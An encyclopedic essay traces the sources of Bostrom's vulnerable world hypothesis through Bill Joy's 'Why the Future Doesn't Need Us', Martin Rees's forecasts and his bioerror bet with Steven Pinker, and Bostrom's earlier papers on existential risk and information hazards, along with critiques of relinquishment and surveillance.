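# Intellectual antecedents of the vulnerable world hypothesis: Bill Joy, Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom's earlier papers

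## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the earlier works behind it

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that continued invention will at some point produce a technology that, by default, devastates civilization. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he argued that a general defence against such a technology would require far stronger policing and global governance than the world has now.

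Much of the argument in Bostrom's 2019 article was already in print. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a warning about new technologies in 2000, and the astronomer Martin Rees published a book on similar dangers in 2003. Bostrom had developed two of the supporting concepts in papers from 2002 and 2011. Establishing how much the article drew on each work requires both comparing their ideas and checking its footnotes.

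### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial discoveries, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. A black ball need not be a machine, because he also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technology.

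Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. In the real history, the physicist Leo Szilard read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make, and today only nine states have nuclear weapons.

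Bostrom argues that secrecy would fail because other physicists would reach the same insight sooner or later. The United States government might ban nuclear physics outside its own secure facilities, but it could not explain why, and the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed right. The remaining option would be to control the ingredients, but civilization can hardly do without metal. Governments could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for a long time and some people would hoard the banned materials. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would be blowing up cities.

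In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, the knowledge of how to build one survives and remains a danger to anyone who rebuilds.

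The example works because it changes only one fact of physics, which nobody knew in 1933, and Szilard, Einstein and Roosevelt behave much as they really did. It is weaker as evidence about the future, because imagining different physics can show that a black ball is a coherent idea but not that the urn contains one.

### The definition

Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom also gives a more exact version. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". There is one way out, which is that civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for a world with three features:

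- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the surveillance and the means of interception that would make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way of solving their coordination problems, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
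- Diverse motivations. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would bring civilization down even if it cost them dearly.

Theorists of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom also uses it to mean that states have limited control over individuals, since murders still happen even though every state forbids them.

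Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The first figure is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population. He compares the second to the Great Depression, which he estimates reduced world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, with most of the loss recovered a few years later.

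Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below human extinction. He is concerned with whether the default outcome is bad enough to justify drastic political change, and he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept a lot more of it to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. The lower threshold makes his terms less clear, because a black ball "destroys" civilization, yet a world could meet the 15 per cent threshold and recover. He names a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, from which there is no recovery.

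Vulnerabilities can also begin and end. In the "easy nukes" story, the period of vulnerability begins when someone discovers the easy method. It ends when an affordable defence arrives, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can make the bomb. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what drives the destruction.

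- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
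- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who reasonably judge it worth using devastate civilization by accident.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom doubts that this would amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape. It plainly would if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

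If each bomb destroys one city, Bostrom's argument depends on there being hundreds of separate attackers. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, or over eight thousand people in a population of eight billion. He cites no measurement for that rate, but he does cite the record of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons.

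The Type-2 cases don't require unusual malice. In "safe first strike," Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever superpower fires first can then expect to come through relatively unscathed, so fear alone could start a war. In "worse global warming," he imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, with an expected rise of 15 or 20 °C, whereas real forecasts are closer to 3 °C. It would take many emitters to cause that much warming, and none of them would need to intend it.

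The Type-0 category rests on the possibility that scientists miscalculate. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists had correctly calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The "strangelets" in the category's name come from a speculative accelerator accident in which ordinary matter turns into "strange matter", destroying the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically nil, but Bostrom argues that their analysis could also contain a mistake.

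### Four ways to stabilize the world

The hypothesis does not imply doom, because its definition allows for a way to avoid it. Bostrom lists four possible ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two hold only limited promise.

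Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology. It could be one or thousands, and Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a single power of ten. This reduces the risk by about 10 per cent if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and by about 5 per cent if it spans six.

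The remaining options are policing and governance. Policing addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, where the threat comes from individuals whom no punishment deters. Type-2a vulnerabilities call for governance because the threat comes from states, and even perfect control at home would not stop a government that wants to strike first. A sufficiently lethal pathogen would call for both, since one state that declined to monitor its citizens would expose all the others.

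Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", but adds that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives the world a reason to build the surveillance he describes, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not conclude that the world should build it, and he leaves other considerations, including the danger of totalitarian rule, outside his scope. He also does not estimate the probability. A reader who thinks it is very small can accept every definition in the article and still reject the surveillance.

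### The earlier works

The worry that a technical civilization might destroy itself is older than Joy's work. Hansard (1945), the British parliamentary record, reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords on 28 November, less than four months after Hiroshima, whether "a scientific society" can continue to exist or must bring about its own destruction. Russell proposed abolishing war and making one international body, strong enough to fight a great power, the sole holder of atomic energy. His proposal resembles the governance part of Bostrom's remedy but not the policing part, for which it has no equivalent.

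Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He foresaw dangers in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology, and called for relinquishment, or giving up certain lines of research in those fields.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) catalogued the ways humanity might go extinct or lose its future. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He had presented an earlier version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization.

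Rees (2003) wrote *Our final hour*, published in Britain as *Our Final Century*, for the general public. The book is about terror, error and environmental disaster. In his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Crispin Tickell quotes Rees's odds that present civilization will survive the century, "no better than 50-50", and wonders whether he is right. Rees was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025 and, according to his publisher Penguin, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012.

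In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) turned from weapons to knowledge. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards but leaves open how common or serious they are.

### Who cites whom

Neither Joy nor Rees appears in the 2019 article's reference list or among the more than thirty people Bostrom thanks in it. He cites his own papers for the two concepts he had already developed. He cites the 2002 paper for differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He cites the 2011 paper twice, once for the concept of an information hazard and once for the warning that research into risks can itself create such hazards.

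Bostrom first mentions Joy in his 2002 paper. In a footnote to his list of sudden extinction scenarios, he refers the reader to the philosopher John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996), which he calls excellent, and then adds that the recent controversy around Joy's article "also drew attention to some of these issues". In the acknowledgments he names Joy among the people whose discussions had benefited the paper, so the two men had talked before it appeared.

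Neither credit is tied to a particular idea, however. The paper comes closest to Joy's theme where Bostrom observes that destructive nanotechnology would need no rare isotopes or large, easily identifiable plants. There he cites *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1980s book on nanotechnology. The 2019 paper also cites Drexler's book, but on whether population growth might make farmland worth fighting over again.

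By 2011, Bostrom was citing both Joy and Rees. His paper from that year cites Joy's essay as a well-known argument for taking the harms of knowledge seriously and relinquishing some research. This is one of two opposed responses that he sketches at the end of the paper without choosing between them; the other is to stay committed to free inquiry and accept the resulting harms. Rees appears alongside Bostrom's own 2002 paper in a note on what an existential risk is, which cites him for the general concept and not for any specific argument.

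Rees also mentions Joy in his book. A reviewer on the website Fourmilab complains that Rees attaches a flattering or dismissive label to almost everyone he names, and lists Joy, "co-founder of Sun Microsystems", among those given milder labels. Rees's book came out a year after Bostrom's 2002 paper, so Rees could have drawn on the paper but not influenced it through the book.

The 2019 article therefore has a documented connection to Joy and Rees only through Bostrom's earlier papers. The lack of a direct citation is weak evidence that they didn't influence the article, since Bostrom clearly knew both authors' work by 2011. Joy may even have influenced its wording. The section on restricting research is headed "Technological relinquishment", and Bostrom had used the word "relinquishment" in 2011 to describe Joy's proposal.

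## Joy and Rees on catastrophe caused by a few people or by accident

Joy proposed relinquishment because he expected new technologies to give individuals destructive power that only states had held. Rees expected much the same. He gave civilization even odds of surviving this century and bet that a biological disaster would happen by 2020.

### Joy's diagnosis

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that he became alarmed in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He groups robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and asks how these technologies differ from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

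Building a nuclear bomb had required raw materials that were effectively unavailable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale operations. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and concluded that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". He called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He also expected commerce to spread these technologies, because companies were developing them for sale, whereas the older weapons came mostly from government laboratories.

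A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or tiny robot that copies itself can keep spreading after its release, so the harm doesn't depend on how much the attacker can build. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, catastrophe takes hundreds of separate attackers if each bomb destroys one city, whereas a single attacker with a replicator might be enough.

Joy feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician who killed three people with bombs over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist. Joy also thought a simple laboratory accident could release nanotechnological replicators that destroy the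 biosphere.

The argument fits some of Joy's technologies better than others. His main fear about robots is that they will displace humanity, which could happen without an extreme individual. His nanotechnology scenario depends on molecular "assemblers". He thought the breakthrough needed to build them was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Genetic engineering is therefore his strongest case. Even there, the phrase "knowledge alone" is an overstatement if it means written information, because laboratory work also takes practised skill.

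### Rees on terror and error

Rees made a similar point in a contribution to the online collection Edge's *2001* (2001). He wrote that thousands or even millions of people would soon be able to make and spread weapons that could cause epidemics. A single fanatic, or "someone who is merely incompetent rather than malign", could cause one without a terrorist network. His 2003 book has a chapter on "terror and error".

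In an article published just before the book, Rees imagined a doomsday machine with "millions of independent fingers on the button", where one irrational act or one mistake could kill everyone. But he thought such a situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very high house of cards. Long before individuals could kill everyone, he wrote, millions of people would be able to cause damage on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. Society might corrode and regress if everyone knew that nobody could prevent the next attack.

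Rees describes a different route to disaster from Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. In his account, many smaller attacks wear society down, and the breakdown could come before anyone has a weapon capable of devastating the world.

In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), written with the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, Rees explained why the loner worries him most. Nobody can predict where a pathogen will spread, which discourages governments and terrorists with specific aims from releasing one. This would not discourage a person who thought there were too many humans and did not care who died. Such a person belongs to what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

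Rees discusses attackers and remedies in his chapter "Perpetrators and palliatives". One possible remedy was surveillance of a kind once confined to police states, according to *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, The Independent's review of the book. Rees had little faith in regulation, which he expected to work about as well worldwide as the drug laws. Bostrom's 2019 case for preventive policing also starts from the limits of ordinary law enforcement.

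### What the even odds refer to

Rees gave even odds to the survival of "our present civilisation" until 2100. Many summaries wrongly imply that he was estimating the chance of human extinction. QBD's bookseller's blurb, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, applies the odds to "our species". Yetman (2026) quotes Rees's sentence correctly, but under the headline *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. When Vision asked Rees in the interview *Our Fragile Future* whether he was predicting the end of the world, he answered "No".

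A collapse of civilization that most people survived, and after which their descendants might rebuild, would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. It would be closer to the "devastation" of his 2019 article. Rees set no threshold for deaths or lost output, so his forecast would be hard to score. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is a risk of about 0.7 per cent a year. The Independent's reviewer considered Rees's estimate largely guesswork.

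### Particle accelerators

Rees also discussed accidents that involve no misuse. His example was a particle-accelerator accident in which strangelets destroy the Earth, the scenario that gave Bostrom's Type-0 category its name. In the South China Morning Post profile *Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*, Rees puts the chance at one in a billion or lower.

Rees discussed such risks under the heading "a Pascalian wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that an enormous stake can outweigh a tiny probability. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them all equals about six expected deaths. The figure would be far higher if it included the future generations who would never be born. Yetman reports that Rees wanted experiments with a possible "doomsday" outcome to go ahead only with public approval.

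Joy had already used the first atomic test as an example. By his account, a revised calculation put the danger of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk would equal about 7,000 expected deaths. Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the alarm, said he later ruled out the possibility entirely.

In both examples, scientists had noticed the danger and tried to estimate it. Bostrom's Type-0 category also covers dangers that scientists miss or badly underestimate. Public approval would offer little protection in those cases, because the public would rely on the same mistaken estimate.

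### The wager with Pinker

In 2002 Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one incident of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting on or before 31 December 2020. He defined bioerror as something that has the same effect as a terror attack but happens inadvertently. New York Press' *Smile!* (2014) quotes a stricter version from his book, in which the event had to have "killed a million people".

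Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. He argued that people see pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts their estimates of the odds, and that a specific kind of extreme event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He also thought few people were eager for senseless destruction, and fewer still had the skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose, but replied that a long run of gradual gains can end in one sudden loss, as in financial markets.

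Covid-19 easily passed the threshold for casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In *The Next Global Disaster Is on Its Way, and We Aren't Ready*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2021) declared it "already clear" that Rees had won, before the virus's origin was known. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But Rees and Pinker agreed to wait because they could not dismiss the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

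In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes that the virus leaked, checked the list in December 2024. He found no such statement and expected none. The rule therefore favoured Pinker, but in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

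By then both Rees and Pinker thought a lab leak was the more likely explanation, even though a leak would have made Rees the winner of their bet. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Rees also hoped that nobody would ever find out the virus's origin, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

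Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The virologist Angela Rasmussen argues for a natural origin in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, also still favour a natural origin, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 446*.

Proof of a leak would support only the "error" half of Rees's case. It would show that an accident at a specialised institute can kill millions, but not that a loner can. Rees's bet also concerns a much smaller disaster than Bostrom's hypothesis does. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion deaths, or 1,200 times the million casualties Rees needed to win.

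### The arithmetic of many capable people

Rees and Pinker reason from the same multiplication and disagree about the numbers that go into it. Suppose that n people are capable of a catastrophic attack, and that each has an independent probability p of attempting one in a given year. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

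1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is small, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), so the result depends only on np, the expected number of attempts a year. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p. In the first column of results, p is one in a million.

| Capable people | At least one attempt a year | If each is ten times less likely to try | If each is ten times more likely to try | At least one success, if 99% of attempts fail |
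|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% | almost 100% | 9.5% |

On Long Bets, Rees wrote that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. With this value of p, an attempt in any given year is very unlikely if a thousand people are capable of one and almost certain if a few million are, so his estimate is compatible with nearly any conclusion about the risk.

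The middle columns show what happens when capability and motive are correlated. p may be lower among capable people than in the general population, because years of scientific training may filter out people who want to destroy the world or give them careers they would not want to lose. But p could be higher among capable people if those who already want to cause a catastrophe seek out the training. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, set out to acquire biological weapons.

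The failure rate matters just as much. If a million capable people make about one attempt a year between them, and only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Pinker's case is strongest here, because he and Rees agree that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complex plots. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent accumulates to about 39 per cent over 50 years if nothing else changes.

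The near-certainties in the table also assume that p is known. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of an attempt with a million capable people falls from 63 to 43 per cent. With ten million it is 50 per cent, and adding more people cannot raise it further.

### Whether policing could enlarge the threat

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual corresponds roughly to p. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. The Ye Wenjie effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

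If Ćirković is right, surveillance meant to stop attackers could create more of them. If a policing system stopped nine out of ten attacks but also made people ten times more likely to attempt one, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same.

Ćirković draws on a novel and on scholarship about totalitarian movements, and he does not estimate the size of the effect. Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo both emerged in democracies, so preventing totalitarian rule would not eliminate the residual. His argument also does not show that all policing backfires, since a measure that catches many attackers and angers few people would still reduce the risk. He adds that an attack would probably require some minimum number of people to work together, which would make the lone perpetrator less dangerous than Rees supposes.

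### Society's capacity to respond

John Seely Brown, of the Xerox research centre PARC, and the writer Paul Duguid published an early reply to Joy, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accused him of "tunnel vision", of following a technology's path while ignoring the society around it. They cited a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would heat homes and power cars. In 1974, experts still expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable until protesters, regulators and consumers turned against it.

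Brown and Duguid also questioned self-replication, the step in Joy's argument that allows one attacker to do unlimited harm. They argued that a replicator depends on its environment. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs, and people can organize against it, as they did with sanitary codes and the tracking of disease. Scientists in connected laboratories watch one another, which discourages releases, helps to trace them and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. Brown and Duguid accepted that the new technologies could do serious damage, but they thought annihilating society would be much harder than Joy supposed. They warned that overestimating the threat could make civil liberties look expendable.

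The objection works well against Joy's claim that there were "no brakes", but less well against the danger of a deliberate attacker. Consumers could boycott modified crops because companies had to sell them openly, whereas someone building a weapon in secret doesn't depend on customers. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) argues in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that defences which usually work against "blind evolution" will fail against a competent attacker who can see them and design around them.

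Esvelt's main historical example also counts against mutual monitoring by scientists. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret bioweapons programme, continued it after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and concealed for decades a 1971 smallpox outbreak that researchers later linked to a weapons test. The example also fits poorly with Joy's focus on lone individuals with knowledge, because the programme was so large. Covid-19 casts further doubt on how easily scientists can trace a release, because years of investigation have not produced agreement on whether one occurred.

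Brown and Duguid's own forecasts were uncertain. They underestimated how quickly language technology would advance, expecting computers to remain far from a five-year-old's linguistic competence.

### The missing data series

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with any of guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He noted that many people in technology believe they can.

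Hanson quoted two people who had found no such trend. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

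Hanson's demand is reasonable for a claim that can sound self-evident. Nathan Myhrvold (2013), a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote in an essay on terrorism that a handful of people "now have the ability to kill millions or even billions". He was describing what he thought was technically feasible, not what small groups have done.

The best reply is that past damage is a poor measure of a rare danger. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 1 per cent, there would still be an 82 per cent chance of 20 years in a row without one. Some relevant tools have also become much cheaper. Rees and Pinker note that the first draft of the human genome took a project with a $3 billion budget, while sequencing a genome now costs less than $1,000. These figures measure access to biotechnology, though, and being able to read DNA falls far short of being able to make a weapon.

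The lack of catastrophic attacks so far is evidence against the most alarming estimates. If a million people had been capable since the start of 2021, and the yearly chance of a successful attack were 63 per cent, the chance of six years without one would be about 0.25 per cent. No known deliberate biological attack in that time has caused close to a million casualties. Either far fewer people are capable, or far fewer than one in a million of them are willing in a given year, or nearly all attempts fail.

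Evidence from 2026 has sharpened the disagreement about where biology is heading. Scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses in the laboratory, but this does not show whether a designed virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) takes the work as a reason to build several layers of defence before the capability advances further. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) quotes with approval the computational biologist Claus Wilke, who thinks physical and biological limits make that combination unlikely.

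It also does not show that an amateur could do the same. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three technical barriers that made such lone attacks very unlikely when it was published, including the need to find a pathogen with epidemic potential and to acquire specialised laboratory skills. The report proposes thresholds for detecting whether AI systems have begun to weaken these barriers. Repeated tests against those thresholds would give Hanson a data series on capability, at least for this route to an attack.

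## Stopping dangerous technology or changing the order of invention

Joy and Rees largely agreed about the danger, but Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, while Rees preferred precautions. In 2002, Bostrom doubted that any ban could hold and proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive.

### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of "technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He never listed these technologies. He did not mean all of genetic engineering, because he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. His worries suggest he mostly meant technologies that can copy themselves outside human control. He also wrote that humanity would have to agree on where it was heading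 before it could understand what to give up.

Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons. By Joy's account, officials realized that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so American research could have ended up arming rogue nations and terrorists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 made relinquishment of these weapons treaty law. Joy hoped that nuclear disarmament would come next and help make relinquishing dangerous technologies a habit. He also described a failed attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949.

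Joy thought that verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to monitor, because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable and bomb tests release measurable radioactivity. The uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can't be separated in the same way. Joy therefore wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Under his plan, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before admitting inspectors, and scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

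The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The 1972 convention has no inspection system and did not stop the secret Soviet programme. It also asked governments to give up weapons, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up potential products. Bostrom's 2019 list treats restricting technology and policing people as separate ways to stabilize the world, but Joy's restrictions would depend on a good deal of surveillance and policing.

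### Narrower limits

Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, shared many of his fears. In *Promise and Peril*, he accepted that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards miniaturization across all of technology, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. Stopping bioengineering, in his view, would mean abandoning people with cancer. He also argued that a broad ban would push research underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise.

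Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His example was a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would require replicators to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them, instead of carrying their own. Kurzweil conceded that this design is impossible in biology, where every organism carries its own genome. This is a serious concession because Joy's warning is most convincing in biology.

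Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. The comparison is not very reassuring for a lethal replicator, because programmers learned to fight computer viruses by dealing with thousands of them, and nobody could learn that way from a plague that ends civilization. He answered that people release computer viruses partly because they rarely kill anyone, and that society would respond far more intensely to something deadly.

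Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than it appeared. Kurzweil described Joy as wanting to halt "broad fields such as nanotechnology", but Joy's essay mostly refers to "certain" technologies and "certain" knowledge. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, rejected even this narrower relinquishment. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

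Rees's 2003 book has a chapter called "Slowing Science Down?". According to a review on Universe Today, he wanted people to keep exploring nature but take extra precautions. In an email exchange that the science writer John Horgan published as *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, he said more firmly that there was no need to "put the brakes on technology". But he was talking about climate change and mass extinction, where new technology such as zero-carbon energy is part of the remedy, so his answer doesn't carry over to engineered pathogens.

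### Existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 paper

In 2002 Bostrom focused on a narrower class of disaster, existential risks. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), which gives six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

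He divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- Crunches: human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with greatly enhanced abilities.
- Shrieks: a posthuman society arises but achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
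- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

Bostrom's definition bears on Joy's proposal because it counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential disaster. Humanity would never reach its potential. Bostrom repeated in 2019 that stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who doesn't regard failing to reach posthumanity as a loss need not accept this. The 2002 paper also lists, among possible crunches, a misguided world government that uses advanced surveillance to stay in power, which is a version of Bostrom's own later remedy.

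Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation. The estimate has no deadline and covers all four classes, so it is not comparable with Rees's even odds that civilization will survive to 2100. Little in the paper depends on it, since Bostrom thought that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve very serious attention.

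### The nanotechnology case

Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of a "bang", his term for sudden extinction, ahead of nuclear war. He ranked an engineered pathogen fifth. Like Joy, he feared that self-copying robots could destroy the biosphere, and he thought one malicious person could release them. He expected a destructive replicator to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence, so the weapon would probably come first. A "period of vulnerability" would follow, in which people would have to keep the weapon out of the wrong hands.

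Later in the paper, Bostrom considers the politics of a scenario in which a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision. Plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have one. Bostrom expects the technology to reach hostile states, then hate groups and perhaps "lone psychopaths", one of whom will sooner or later use it. The only option he sees is to stop the spread until defences are ready.

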